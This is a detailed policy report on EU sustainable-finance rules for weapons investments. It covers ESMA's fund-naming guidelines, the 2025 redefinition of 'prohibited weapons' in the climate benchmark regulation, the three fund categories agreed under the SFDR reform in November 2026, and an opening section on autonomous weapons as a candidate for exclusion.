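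The evidence suggests that fossil fuels drove these decisions. Managers had lobbied against the Paris-aligned exclusions in particular. ESMA used lists from the campaign group Urgewald to identify companies above the fossil-fuel thresholds. It then compared about 4,000 funds, allowing for differences such as size, age and returns. Funds that held any of these companies were about 60 percent more likely to change their names than funds that held none. Each extra percentage point of a fund's portfolio invested in these companies raised the probability by about two points.

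Among funds with fossil-fuel holdings, those with a US-based manager were about 65 percent more likely to change their names than those with an EU-based one. Among funds without such holdings, the two groups changed their names at similar rates. ESMA linked the difference to growing opposition to ESG investing in the United States.

### Whether funds sold anything

ESMA found large changes in what ESG-named funds owned, but much of the change came from renaming funds. Before the changes, funds with environmental, impact or sustainability terms in their names held €17.4 billion in companies above the fossil-fuel thresholds. If their portfolios had stayed the same, the new names alone would have cut that figure to €5.9 billion. Funds without ESG terms now held most of the rest. Renaming gave investors more accurate labels but did not cause those companies to lose any shareholders.

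Funds that kept their ESG terms and had to apply the fossil-fuel rules also cut their holdings in fossil-fuel companies by more than 40 percent, or about €5 billion, from April 2024 to May 2025. Funds that removed the terms cut theirs by only about €500 million. ESMA cautioned that investors were withdrawing money from the funds that kept the terms, which forced some sales, and that the decline had begun before the final guidelines. The difference between the groups may also reflect what managers already intended, since those who planned to sell oil shares had less reason to rename their funds.

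ESMA did not measure whether funds sold shares in weapons companies. Morningstar found in March 2025 that fewer funds held "contentious stocks" than a year before, but that category covered all the exclusions, not just weapons, and some funds might keep such shares because of differences in data and interpretation.

The amount at stake in weapons was almost certainly smaller. The 4,000 funds in ESMA's portfolio analysis managed about €2 trillion. If they had invested all of it in an unscreened MSCI World index, about 0.44 percent, or €9 billion, would have been in companies that fail MSCI's controversial-weapons screen. The actual amount was probably far lower, because MSCI's screen covers more than the four weapon types in indicator 14, many of these funds held bonds, and a large share already avoided producers of these weapons. For most managers, complying with the weapons clause probably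 meant checking a vendor's list and adding a sentence to the prospectus.

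## The 2025 change from "controversial" to "prohibited" weapons

In 2025 the European Commission replaced "controversial weapons" in Article 12 with "prohibited weapons", a term that covers only anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, biological weapons and chemical weapons. The change was part of a programme to rearm Europe. The new definition removed much of the uncertainty about which weapons counted and made clear that nuclear weapons did not count.

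### How rearmament reopened the definition

On 6 March 2025 the leaders of the EU's member states asked the Commission to remove rules that were slowing the growth of the arms industry. A white paper later that month set out plans under which defence investment could reach about €800 billion over four years. The Commission then surveyed the public until 22 April and met governments and companies to ask which rules were hindering the industry.

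The European Commission responded on 17 June with a package of proposals, the *Defence Readiness Omnibus* (2025). Most of it concerned procurement, building permits, chemicals and the movement of arms between member states. In the one paragraph on sustainable finance, the Commission repeated that EU rules did not prevent anyone from financing defence. It then "clarified" that the climate benchmark exclusions should cover only weapons prohibited by conventions to which most member states belong.

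The change was substantive. Under the old definition, an index provider that excluded nuclear weapons or depleted uranium could rely on a treaty or national law that referred to them, but under the June test it no longer could. Fund managers had less to adjust to because ESMA had said six months earlier that national authorities could use the four weapon types in indicator 14.

### Adoption and the vote in Parliament

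The Commission adopted the amendment on 28 August. Andrius Kubilius, the commissioner for defence, signed it, although it changed a financial regulation. The Commission reissued the text on 3 November to add a reference to a supporting document, so some papers give that date instead.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a delegated regulation but cannot amend it. Financial officials from the member states were due to examine the text on 31 October (Council of the European Union, *Notice of Meeting*, 2025). In Parliament, the conservative member Johan Van Overtveldt had already asked for clearer disclosure rules for "conventional defense activities" in a draft committee report (Roux, *Clearer green-finance rules for defense find support in EU Parliament*, 2025).

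The Socialists and Democrats, the Greens and The Left each tried to stop the amendment. Members could not vote for a different list, and an objection needed the votes of a majority of all members, not just of those present. All three objections failed on 26 November, according to the minutes in the European Parliament's *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)* (2025). Soler and Genovese (2025) write in *EU opens door to ESG labels for companies producing 'controversial' weapons* that Parliament thereby "de facto approved" the change.

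The opponents disagreed among themselves about rearmament. The Socialists granted in their motion that the times merited "substantial investments in defence". The Left asked for a separate vote on those words, according to another European Parliament record of the session.

The amendment, which Europalov's *Finansielle referanseverdier* (2025) identifies as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1775, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 30 December 2025. It took effect on 19 January 2026, but providers of existing climate benchmarks had until 30 June to comply, according to the law firm Elvinger Hoss' *Sustainable finance update (asset management)* (2026). New and existing Paris-aligned indices could therefore follow different definitions for more than five months.

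The Commission allowed the extra time because funds that track the indices might have to trade. If a provider readmits a company with a weight of 0.2 percent, a €1 billion fund that tracks the index has to buy €2 million of the company's shares. Elvinger Hoss advised managers of funds with ESG terms in their names to check their exclusion policies, since ESMA's guidelines refer to the clause that had changed.

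### What the definition requires

Article 12 now excludes companies involved in "any activities related to prohibited weapons". The European Commission's *Amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1818 as regards the definition of prohibited weapons* (2025) defines these weapons in four steps:

- It names the four types.
- It describes them as weapons whose use, possession, development, transfer, manufacture and stockpiling are all "expressly prohibited".
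- The prohibition must come from international arms conventions to which the majority of member states are parties.
- The conventions are those listed in an annex.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) lists the four treaties and, for each weapon, the treaty article that defines it. A company that makes only munitions exempt from the cluster munitions convention therefore now clearly passes the weapons test for climate benchmarks, whereas indicator 14 leaves the treatment of such a company unclear.

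The August text is stricter than the June test about what counts as a ban. For example, an international protocol forbids armies to use or transfer blinding lasers, and most member states have joined it, so a provider could have argued under the June test that these lasers were prohibited. They do not count as prohibited under the August text because the protocol does not forbid companies to make them.

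Read strictly, the wording raises a problem even for biological weapons. The 1972 convention bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and keeping them, but its articles do not expressly mention use, which the Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans. The parties to the 1972 convention have since agreed that it also rules out use, and the Commission names biological weapons in any case. Sustainalytics found no listed companies that make them, so the problem has no practical effect. But the mismatch suggests that the Commission chose the four types of weapon first and described them afterwards.

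Index providers cannot extend the list by applying the conditions themselves. If twenty member states joined a new treaty that banned blinding lasers completely, the lasers would meet every general condition, but companies that made them could stay in a Paris-aligned index until the Commission amended both the definition and the annex. It is less clear what would happen if most member states left the cluster munitions convention, because the regulation would still name the weapons but they would no longer fit its description of them.

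The amendment also kept the words "any activities related to", so although providers now know which weapons are covered, they still have to decide which companies are involved with them.

### The longer lists that the Commission refused

While the Commission was drafting, three member states commented on the scope of the definition, and their comments included suggestions to widen it. The Commission did not name the states or the weapons. It rejected the suggestions for three reasons. Some treaties restrict only the use of a weapon and do not prohibit companies from developing or producing it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the recognised nuclear powers free to keep their arsenals. Other weapons have no treaty against them, and the Commission wanted a definition that was "legally grounded".

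Opponents in Parliament named the weapons they wanted to keep out. The Commission's reasons apply to them as follows.

| Weapon | Why it fails the definition |
|---|---|
| Incendiary weapons, undetectable fragments | A protocol bans or limits use but not manufacture |
| Blinding lasers | A protocol bans use and transfer but not manufacture |
| Nuclear weapons | The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to have them, and few member states have joined the 2017 ban |
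| Depleted uranium | No treaty deals specifically with it |
| Autonomous weapons | No treaty deals specifically with them |

These reasons make sense if a treaty ban is the right test, but the law behind the climate labels tests for significant harm to environmental, social or governance objectives. Schirdewan, Botenga and colleagues (2025) argue in The Left's objection, *Motion for a resolution on the Commission delegated regulation*, that counting treaty members leaves no room to ask whether a weapon has a "severe, disproportionate or indiscriminate impact" on civilians or on nature. States also weigh a weapon's military value before they give it up, so the lack of a ban is weak evidence that the weapon does little harm.

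The Commission defended the change mainly on grounds of legal certainty. The old definition had confused index providers, and the treaties use the term "prohibited weapons", not "controversial weapons". Providers' need for clarity was a reason to close the list, but not to keep it short, since a list of eight named weapons would have been just as clear as a list of four. The Commission could have judged for itself that depleted uranium does significant harm and added it by name, as Belgium did in its law on investment. The reason for the short list must have been either the authority of treaties or the wish to finance defence.

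Schirdewan and colleagues also warned that the new test would make it harder to add other weapons later, such as autonomous weapons. Under the old wording, a provider could have excluded a new type of weapon as soon as a treaty, a UN principle or a relevant national law referred to it. In practice nobody could be sure when that had happened, so losing this flexibility matters less than it seems.

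### Counting the member states

The majority condition came into force just as member states were leaving one of the four treaties. Every EU country was still a party to the Mine Ban Treaty when they announced their plans to withdraw in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ceased to be bound on 27 December, three days before the Commission published the new definition. The mine-clearance charity MAG gave 10 January 2026 as Finland's withdrawal date and 20 February as Poland's. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* described the withdrawals as the largest number from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

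The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the application of the sustainable finance framework* (2025), a guide for investors in defence, lists the EU member states that are parties to the cluster munitions convention. The list has twenty entries but includes Austria twice, so the correct count is nineteen. The other eight member states, Cyprus, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, are not listed.

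A majority of the EU's 27 members is 14.

| Convention | EU members still party after the exits | Further exits that would end the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 27 | 14 |
| Chemical weapons | 27 | 14 |
| Anti-personnel mines | 22 | 9 |
| Cluster munitions | 19 | 6 |

The definition therefore still applies for now, even to cluster munitions. Six more governments would have to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions before anyone could argue that these weapons no longer qualified.

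The exits matter more for companies in the countries concerned. All five states that left the mine treaty border Russia, and none belongs to the cluster munitions convention, so neither treaty now prohibits them from making these weapons. Human Rights Watch noted that Finland and Poland have both produced anti-personnel mines in the past. If a Finnish company began making mines for the country's army, the government might see them as part of the readiness that the Commission wants to finance, but the company would still be barred from every Paris-aligned index and every fund with "ESG" in its name.

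The Commission mentioned the withdrawals in a footnote to its notice but kept mines on the list. On this point its treaty test restricts European defence companies, although it adopted the test partly to help them. Governments that support the mine ban have criticised the withdrawals cautiously. Canada regretted them but blamed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its threats to other neighbours, according to *Legality and Reality* (2026), a paper from the Estonian defence institute ICDS.

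### The dispute over nuclear weapons

The Left's best legal argument concerned nuclear weapons. All 27 member states are parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids all of them except France from making or possessing nuclear weapons. Schirdewan and colleagues concluded that the Commission was applying its own majority test "in a biased manner".

In its notice, the European Commission replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not affect the programmes of states that already had nuclear weapons in 1968. A separate treaty bans nuclear weapons, but Austria, Ireland and Malta were the only EU member states that had signed it. Eleven more would have to join to make a majority.

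This reading of the definition is correct. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows France to keep its nuclear weapons and does not ban anyone from using them. But the Commission, which wrote the definition, could have counted states differently. It counted the member states that belong to a treaty banning the weapon for all its parties. If it had counted the member states that are forbidden by treaty to make the weapon, nuclear weapons would have qualified as prohibited, with 26 out of 27.

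The Commission could also have taken a middle course by excluding only companies that make nuclear weapons for countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the investors who wrote to index providers in 2019 had proposed. That would have left Europe's own suppliers unaffected. The Commission did not discuss this option in its explanation, nor did The Left in its motion.

Far more money depends on nuclear weapons than on the other contested types. In MSCI World, the companies that failed MSCI's nuclear rule in 2025 had four times the combined weight of those that failed its controversial-weapons rule. The nuclear group included Airbus and Safran, which also make much of Europe's conventional equipment. Marc Botenga, who co-wrote The Left's motion, told Soler and Genovese that the amendment was meant to boost the production of incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons.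 Judging by the index weights, the large nuclear contractors appear to have had more to gain.

Other objections concerned the climate label. The Socialist Jonás Fernández complained that the amendment made the word "green" meaningless, because indices could now include assets that do not help the climate. Schirdewan and colleagues argued that investment in these weapons contradicts environmental sustainability. That argument would also justify excluding tanks and fighter jets, which the climate labels never excluded. A stronger version of the complaint is that a saver who buys a Paris-aligned fund may reasonably assume it holds no nuclear weapons companies, and nothing in the name indicates that it might.

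### How much capital the change could free

The European Commission argued that the arms industry was short of money partly because banks and funds had policies against financing it. According to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), easier access to finance could bring defence companies up to €4.7 billion a year in extra investment and create 26,000 to 33,000 jobs a year.

Those figures cover all the financial measures in the June package, including changes for public lenders, and the Commission gave no separate estimate for the benchmark amendment. They are also based on the assumption that the package will remove some of the barriers to investing in defence, which is the question at issue. The staff acknowledged that data on the sector were poor and that the modelling relied heavily on their own assessments.

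The amendment probably has little direct effect on the supply of capital, because index funds mostly buy existing shares. These funds invest in large companies, and several of the biggest nuclear contractors, such as RTX and Boeing, are American. The Commission was most worried about small and medium-sized European manufacturers, few of which are in any broad index.

An indirect effect is more plausible. A bank's compliance department may refuse a loan to an ammunition maker because it cannot tell whether "controversial weapons" covers the company's products. The department can settle this by checking an official list of four types, even though Article 12 does not apply to loans. The Commission gave no data on how often banks refuse loans for this reason.

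Many funds had already invested in the arms industry before the change. The number of ESG equity funds with exposure to nuclear arms had grown by more than 50 percent since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited by Soler and Genovese. *„Sustainable“ Investments Financing Depleted Uranium Weapons in Ukraine* (2026), by ICBUW, a coalition against uranium weapons, cites press investigations from late 2024 that found funds marketed as sustainable had invested in arms manufacturers. These included General Dynamics, which makes the depleted uranium tank rounds that the United States sent to Ukraine.

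These holdings show that many managers already thought a sustainable fund could own such companies, and ICBUW itself described the new rules as formalising an emerging practice. The holdings do not show that the old clause had failed, because in late 2024 it bound only climate benchmarks, the funds that tracked them and newly created funds with ESG names.

### A minimum that may become the norm

The Commission called its definition a "minimum threshold". National bans remain in force, so a Belgian fund still cannot finance depleted uranium weapons. Index providers may also exclude more than the four types, so a Paris-aligned index can still leave out nuclear weapons companies.

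In a notice to investors published on the same day as the amendment, however, the European Commission encouraged fund managers, supervisors and the organisations that award ESG labels to base their exclusions on the four-weapon list and to judge other defence companies case by case. It added that a blanket exclusion of defence companies would conflict with EU law. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the notice, which describes the rules as disclosure requirements and leaves investors free to choose what they hold. The notice is guidance and creates no new duty, but a manager who wants to avoid trouble with a supervisor could easily treat the official minimum as the most that a fund should exclude.

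The Commission objected especially to exclusions based on revenue, because they are hardest on small companies that have no civilian business. A fund that excludes any company earning more than 10 percent of its revenue from arms would exclude a firm with €18 million of ammunition sales out of €20 million in revenue. It would keep a conglomerate with €5 billion of arms sales out of €60 billion, or 8.3 percent, although the conglomerate's arms business is nearly 280 times as large. The Commission's objection is sound if the aim is to avoid financing weapons. An investor who wants to avoid companies that depend on war for their revenue may still prefer a revenue test.

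Under the notice, managers may also conclude, after a careful assessment, that a European arms manufacturer contributes to a social objective by safeguarding peace and security. If the company also does no significant harm and is well governed, its shares can count as a sustainable investment. The Commission said there was no presumption that such companies qualify, and asked managers not to presume that they don't.

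The old term also remains in other EU rules. It still appears in the notice as the name for the four types of weapon in the discussion of indicator 14. The amendment did not change the standard form for ESG indices, on which providers still choose their own legal basis for calling a weapon controversial. A provider that counts nuclear weapons as controversial could therefore run a Paris-aligned index that contains no companies involved in prohibited weapons and still report several percent exposure to controversial weapons on the form.

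### What investors dropped and what they kept

UBS opened its sustainable funds to arms manufacturers in 2025 and dropped the kind of revenue limit that the Commission criticises. It kept its ban on controversial weapons, which covers nuclear bombs as well as mines and cluster munitions, and declined to explain the change, according to Swissinfo.

Ethos, a foundation that advises shareholders, thought the bank was sending the wrong signal. Its spokesman accepted that weapons can serve self-defence, but said it is often hard to find out who ends up using them. Swissmem, the association of Swiss engineering companies, was pleased. Its director, Stefan Brupbacher, said the association had complained for years about banks and funds that discriminated against arms companies, and that the response had usually been understanding but almost no action.

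A revenue limit on all military goods applies equally to makers of air-defence missiles and other arms companies, which became hard to justify to European clients after Russia invaded Ukraine. A ban on mines and cluster munitions barely reduces returns, and most European governments still support it. The case for excluding nuclear weapons falls between these two, and asset managers disagree about it.

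Other Swiss managers did not change their policies. Swisscanto, owned by Zurich's cantonal bank, generally excludes arms manufacturers from its sustainable fund and allows industrial companies into its "responsible" products if weapons technology accounts for less than 5 percent of their turnover. It excludes controversial weapons from all its products and told Swissinfo that it had no plans to change its criteria.

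## The weapons exclusion in the EU's revised fund categories

In November 2026 the EU agreed to sort funds that make sustainability claims into three categories. Under the Commission's proposal and the member states' negotiating text, funds in all three would have to exclude companies involved in prohibited weapons, meaning the four types banned by treaty. The Commission first wrote this rule for two climate indices, but it would now cover investment funds, insurance products and pension products.

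### From disclosure to categories

SFDR tells managers what to disclose, but many used its Articles 8 and 9 as quality labels. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) called this a misuse. Funds and other products under the two articles held almost half the assets managed in the EU, although neither article set clear criteria for what a fund could own.

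The Commission published the proposal on 20 November 2025, six days before Parliament voted on the new definition of prohibited weapons. It described the reform as fully consistent with its plans to improve the defence industry's access to finance. Those plans would have conflicted with a fund category that excluded all arms makers, but not with one that excluded only makers of the four banned types.

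The member states settled their position in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated 19 June. They announced it on 24 June, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Council agrees position on simpler transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026). Parliament's economic committee had its own position by September. Negotiations between Parliament and the Council began in mid-October, according to Eurosif's *SFDR review* (2026). They ended on 19 November, as the European Commission confirmed the next day in *Commission welcomes political agreement to simplify transparency rules for sustainable financial products* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to approve the result formally.

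### Three categories and one weapons clause

The categories differ in what a fund claims to do, and in each, at least 70 percent of the fund's investments must support that claim. The Council's text excludes companies mainly by referring to Article 12(1) of the climate benchmark regulation. Point (a) of that article covers weapons, (b) tobacco, (c) violations of global conduct standards, (d) coal, and (e) to (g) oil, gas and high-emission electricity.

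| Category | What the fund claims | Article 12(1) exclusions | Further fossil-fuel exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable | It invests in companies or projects that are already sustainable, or contributes to an environmental or social goal | (a) to (g) | Companies that develop new coal, oil or gas projects, or have no plan to leave coal power |
| Transition | It invests in companies or projects on a credible path to sustainability | (a) to (c) | Coal, oil and gas producers, unless they meet conditions on investment and emissions |
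| ESG basics | It takes sustainability into account in other ways, for example by choosing companies with above-average ESG ratings | (a) to (d) | None |

The Commission had also wanted the coal exclusion in all three categories, but the Council replaced it in the transition category with the conditional rule. Neither made an exception for weapons companies that promise to change. An oil producer can enter a transition fund by investing in cleaner activities and adopting a plan to cut its emissions, but a cluster-munitions maker with a credible plan to leave the business within three years is excluded until it has left.

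The weapons exclusion covers the whole fund, not just the 70 percent that must be invested in line with the fund's claim. A fund of €100 million can use the other €30 million to spread risk, hedge or keep cash available, provided these investments do not contradict the claim, but it cannot invest any of the €100 million in a landmine producer. This closes the gap in SFDR's present harm test.

New funds may take up to three years to reach the 70 percent threshold. The Council of the EU did not allow this delay for the exclusions, so a fund would have to leave out weapons companies from the start. A fund that invests in other funds must also apply the exclusions to its entire portfolio. If it holds one ordinary index fund that owns a cluster-munitions maker, it presumably does not meet the exclusions, even if all its other holdings qualify.

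Funds that follow the investment rules for EU climate benchmarks qualify without separate checks on their aims and exclusions. Those that follow the Paris-aligned rules qualify for the sustainable or transition category, and those that follow the Climate Transition rules qualify for the transition category. Both sets of rules already contain the weapons clause.

The articles in the Council's text do not limit the exclusions to part of a fund's portfolio, and a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, cannot override them. However, one recital could suggest a loophole for funds with at least 15 percent of their investments in activities that the EU taxonomy classifies as environmentally sustainable. These funds automatically meet the 70 percent condition, and the recital says they must apply the exclusions to the rest of their portfolios. That could suggest that such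 a fund may own part of an industrial group for its wind turbines even if the group also makes cluster munitions.

### Green bonds and government debt

The exclusions apply to companies, with an exception for bonds that finance specified projects. As under ESMA's guidelines, a fund may buy a European Green Bond from any company. It may also buy other bonds of this kind if the money does not pay for an excluded activity and the company has not violated the conduct standards in point (c).

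If an industrial group sells a green bond to pay for a €100 million wind turbine factory, it can spend its own cash on a €50 million cluster-munitions plant. The exception controls what the fund's money pays for, but it may still make the weapons business easier to finance.

The rule is stricter about conduct than about weapons. If the same group had seriously violated labour standards, a fund could not buy its bond for the turbine factory unless the bond was a European Green Bond. The Council of the EU did not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that a weapons factory is a separate project that the bond need not finance, whereas bad conduct is a reason to distrust the issuer.

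Governments are exempt from the exclusions. A Finnish company that started making anti-personnel mines would be barred from all three categories, but the funds could still buy Finnish government bonds, even if the government were the company's only customer. In the sustainable category, ordinary government bonds do not count towards the 70 percent. In the transition category, bonds from EU public bodies can make up at most 15 percentage points of the 70, and ESG basics has no such cap. The Council made these exceptions because insurers and pension funds must often hold large amounts of government debt.

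### Who could change the list

Because all three categories refer to Article 12, one amendment to that article could strengthen or weaken the exclusion for all of them and for climate benchmarks. For example, if the Commission added depleted uranium to the list of prohibited weapons, the change would apply to climate benchmarks and, under the Council's text, normally to every fund in the three categories. The Commission can start such a change itself, as it did in 2025.

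The shared list makes it harder to set different weapons rules for different kinds of fund. If lawmakers wanted to exclude nuclear weapons companies from sustainable funds but allow them in ESG basics funds, they would need to change SFDR itself, because redefining prohibited weapons in Article 12 would affect both categories.

The Council's text gives the Commission a separate power to allow "limited permitted deviations" from the exclusions. Its examples are hedging and delayed sales of assets that are hard to sell. For instance, a fund might hedge against a market fall with a contract on a broad share index that includes a few weapons makers. This power lets the Commission relax the exclusions in particular cases but not add to them.

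Under another recital, the exclusions should "reflect politically agreed environmental and social goals" and rely on data that companies publish or that managers can reasonably estimate. The four weapon types easily meet the first criterion, but nuclear weapons do not, because EU governments disagree about them. The recital creates no separate legal test, but a government could cite it to oppose a longer list of exclusions.

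National authorities could not add their own conditions to the three categories. A supervisor could not, for example, refuse the sustainable category to a fund because it owned Thales. Managers could still exclude more companies than the law requires if they disclosed the extra exclusions, and private labels could set stricter conditions. The Council of the EU would also make managers disclose which data vendors they use and, where available, an overview of the vendors' methods. The Commission had wanted managers to provide this only on request. A client could then find out which vendors' research a manager used to exclude prohibited-weapons companies, but might not learn which companies those vendors had named.

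### What the November agreement settled

The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı gives the fullest account of the deal in *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek*, its report of the Council's announcement. The negotiators kept several of the main elements.

| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council, June 2026 | Agreement, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | Three | Three | Three |
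| Investments that must serve the claim | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Weapons | Excluded from all three | Excluded from all three | "Harmful sectors and activities" excluded; weapons not named in the report |
| Producers of fossil fuels in transition funds | Excluded if they develop new projects | Allowed on conditions | Allowed on conditions |
| Alternative funds sold only to professionals | Must follow the category rules | May opt out | May opt out |
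| Start | 18 months after entry into force | 24 months after entry into force | Two years after publication |

*Green finance reform* (2026), a statement by Renew Europe, also mentions "clear exclusion and contribution criteria" but does not list the exclusions. Renew Europe is the political group of Parliament's chief negotiator, Gerben-Jan Gerbrandy. The weapons clause probably survived, since the Commission and the Council had both put it in every category and ESMA already applies it to funds with ESG names. Public criticism of the Commission and Council drafts was also mostly about fossil fuels.

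The negotiators may have kept the same exclusions but replaced the reference to Article 12 with a list in SFDR itself. Funds would then exclude the same companies at first, but a later change to Article 12 would affect only the benchmarks, not the fund categories.

### What happens to indicator 14

The reform would repeal Delegated Regulation 2022/1288, which contains indicator 14, and delete the duty to publish a firm-wide statement of adverse impacts. Parliament's committee had wanted to restore some firm-wide disclosures. According to Renew Europe, the agreement scraps the fourteen adverse-impact indicators at that level.

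For funds in the three categories, an exclusion of controversial-weapons companies replaces the indicator that reports exposure to them. A fund could not use any of the categories while it held shares in a cluster-munitions maker, even if it reported the holding. The exclusion also covers more companies than the indicator, at least if it keeps the broader wording of Article 12.

The public loses information about all other funds. Suppose a manager has €4 billion in categorised funds, which own no controversial-weapons producers, and €6 billion in ordinary index funds, which have 0.3 percent of their money in such producers. That is €18 million, or 0.18 percent of the manager's €10 billion. Today the manager's yearly statement would include the 0.18 percent. After the reform, the categorised funds would confirm that they complied with the exclusions, but nobody would have to report the €18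 million.

Under the Council of the EU's mandate, the firm-wide statement would disappear as soon as the regulation entered into force, about two years before the new categories applied. Until then, managers would still use indicator 14 to judge whether a sustainable investment does significant harm, because the old definition of a sustainable investment would remain in place. Insurers and pension providers could keep following the old rules for another year.

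The Commission would then write new lists of indicators in a delegated regulation. The Council's text calls for a voluntary list to help managers measure whether a fund achieves what it claims, and a second list to measure the harm done by the companies in sustainable and transition funds. Managers of those funds would have to choose at least three indicators from the second list, or use others if they could show that none on the list was relevant. ESG basics funds would not have to report on harm.

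Both lists would build on the present indicators, so a weapons indicator could return. It would be of little use in these funds, since they exclude the companies it counts, and a manager could choose three other indicators anyway. According to Anadolu Ajansı, the agreement makes some indicators mandatory, including greenhouse gas emissions and effects on biodiversity for sustainable funds, and greenhouse gas emissions and fossil fuels for transition funds. The agency's report does not mention weapons among them.

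The European Supervisory Authorities, which drafted indicator 14, would have a smaller role. The Commission would consult experts from the member states, but would consult the Authorities only "where appropriate". Parliament and the Council would have three months to object to the lists, and either could extend that period by another three months. Anyone who wanted a new indicator would therefore have to persuade the Commission first.

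### Funds outside the categories

The agreement reserves ESG claims in names and marketing for funds in one of the three categories. ESMA's guidelines already restrict fund names, but they do not cover pension products or insurance-based investments. The Council wanted to give these products an extra year partly because their providers would have to apply the exclusions for the first time. Under the agreement, a pension plan marketed as "green" would have to drop any landmine producer.

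A fund outside the categories could still mention sustainability in its documents. The Council's text would limit these mentions to less than a tenth of the space used to describe the investment strategy, and require a statement that the fund does not meet the minimum criteria. Gerbrandy told Renew Europe that such a disclaimer was his idea.

These limits may cause trouble for funds that exclude controversial weapons and little else, such as those that track MSCI's screened World index. Removing five of 1,320 companies does not show that 70 percent of the remaining investments meet a sustainability standard. Such a fund might also own coal or tobacco companies, so it would probably not qualify even for ESG basics. If supervisors treated "ex controversial weapons" as a sustainability claim, the manager would have to remove those words from the fund's name, even though they are accurate. Clients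 who want this one exclusion could then find it harder to identify a fund that offers it.

Alternative investment funds, such as private equity and hedge funds, can opt out of the categories if they accept only professional investors. The Council of the EU argued that these investors are more likely to have the information they need. Large pension funds and insurers can ask a manager whether a fund owns weapons makers, and many have their own exclusion lists. But if a fund opted out, the law would no longer guarantee that it owned none.

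If the EU published the regulation in March 2027, most of the new rules would apply from March 2029, giving managers two years to prepare. After the Council's decision, the law firm Morrison Foerster advised managers in *EU Sustainable Finance* (2026) to keep following the present rules and begin working out which category might suit each product.

### Objections to the reform

Eurosif, a European association for sustainable finance, regretted that both Parliament's committee and the Council wanted the professional opt-out (Eurosif, 2026). It feared that the opt-out would split the market and deprive professional investors of important information. The committee had proposed barring exempt funds from using sustainability terms in their names or marketing, and Eurosif insisted on keeping this safeguard. Without it, a private equity fund could call itself "sustainable" while owning a company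 that no retail fund with that name could hold.

Eurosif's main complaint about the transition category was that oil and gas companies could qualify while still expanding. For example, a company might invest €10 billion a year, including €2 billion in activities that meet the taxonomy's standards and €5 billion in new oil and gas fields. It would meet the Council's requirement that at least 20 percent of investment go to taxonomy activities, and could qualify if it also had an acceptable plan to cut emissions. Parliament's committee wanted companies to invest more in taxonomy activities than in fossil-fuel expansion, which would have excluded this company. Eurosif welcomed this condition but thought the whole test had become too complicated and still might not identify companies that were really changing. It preferred to judge a company's overall strategy and spending.

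EUbusiness' *EU governments bow to fossil fuel interests in sustainable finance rulebook* (2026), published on the day of the Council's announcement, was harsher. It accused member states of abandoning science as the benchmark for a credible transition. The final agreement kept the 20 percent rule but requires the share to rise over time. Companies must also have a time-bound plan to cut emissions in line with the Paris Agreement, according to Anadolu Ajansı.

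Eurosif also objected that neither the committee nor the Council had proposed specific criteria for funds with social aims. The rules on weapons, tobacco and conduct would keep some harmful companies out of such a fund, but would not show that the fund did any social good.

Eurosif also objected that the sustainable category no longer required investments to "do no significant harm". The Council of the EU's text deletes SFDR's definition of a sustainable investment, which contains that test, and relies on exclusions and disclosure instead. The Council reported that the old approach had not produced a robust or comparable way to prevent harm, and considered the benchmark exclusions a success. For the four prohibited weapons, this is a reasonable exchange, because a ban leaves managers less room to make excuses.

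The change is worse for harms that are not on the exclusion list. The old test at least required managers to explain why an investment did no significant harm. Under the Council's text, a manager would have to identify and disclose a fund's main adverse impacts but could keep the companies that caused them, unless an exclusion applied. A company that made a harmful new weapon could therefore stay in a sustainable fund until the EU changed the list, provided it met the other conditions.

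## Autonomous weapons as a candidate for exclusion

Autonomous weapons are closer to the existing exclusion lists than any other AI product, because they are weapons and governments have discussed restricting them for more than ten years. But no treaty bans them, and in November 2026 governments gave themselves two more years to work on possible rules. The EU's list of prohibited weapons depends on treaties, so it will not include autonomous weapons soon. Index providers, banks and pension funds can act without a treaty, but they must find out which companies make the weapons, which is harder than it was for landmines.

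### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) has drafted possible rules. Its draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can meet this description even if a human sets the target's parameters beforehand, or if it only destroys objects and kills nobody.

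States disagreed even over the word "lethal". According to SIPRI, most wanted to delete it, but a few, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted on keeping it.

On 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its final report, its chair said that whether a weapon meets the definition depends on what it is capable of doing, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function.

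The chair also distinguished between targets chosen by soldiers and targets chosen by the weapon. If soldiers identify a particular tank formation and send a drone against it, they have chosen the target. If they tell the drone to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the drone chooses, so it falls under the definition. Since the definition depends on what a weapon can do, a drone that can choose its own targets presumably counts even if its army normally uses it against targets soldiers have chosen.

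The definition only sets the scope of the talks. Most weapons that meet it would remain legal under the group's drafts, so an investor who used it as a screen would exclude far more companies than the proposed rules would affect.

### The review conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to a review conference in Geneva, where the convention's 128 member states could have opened treaty negotiations. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 member states ready to negotiate. By early September the number had reached 70, a majority, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026).

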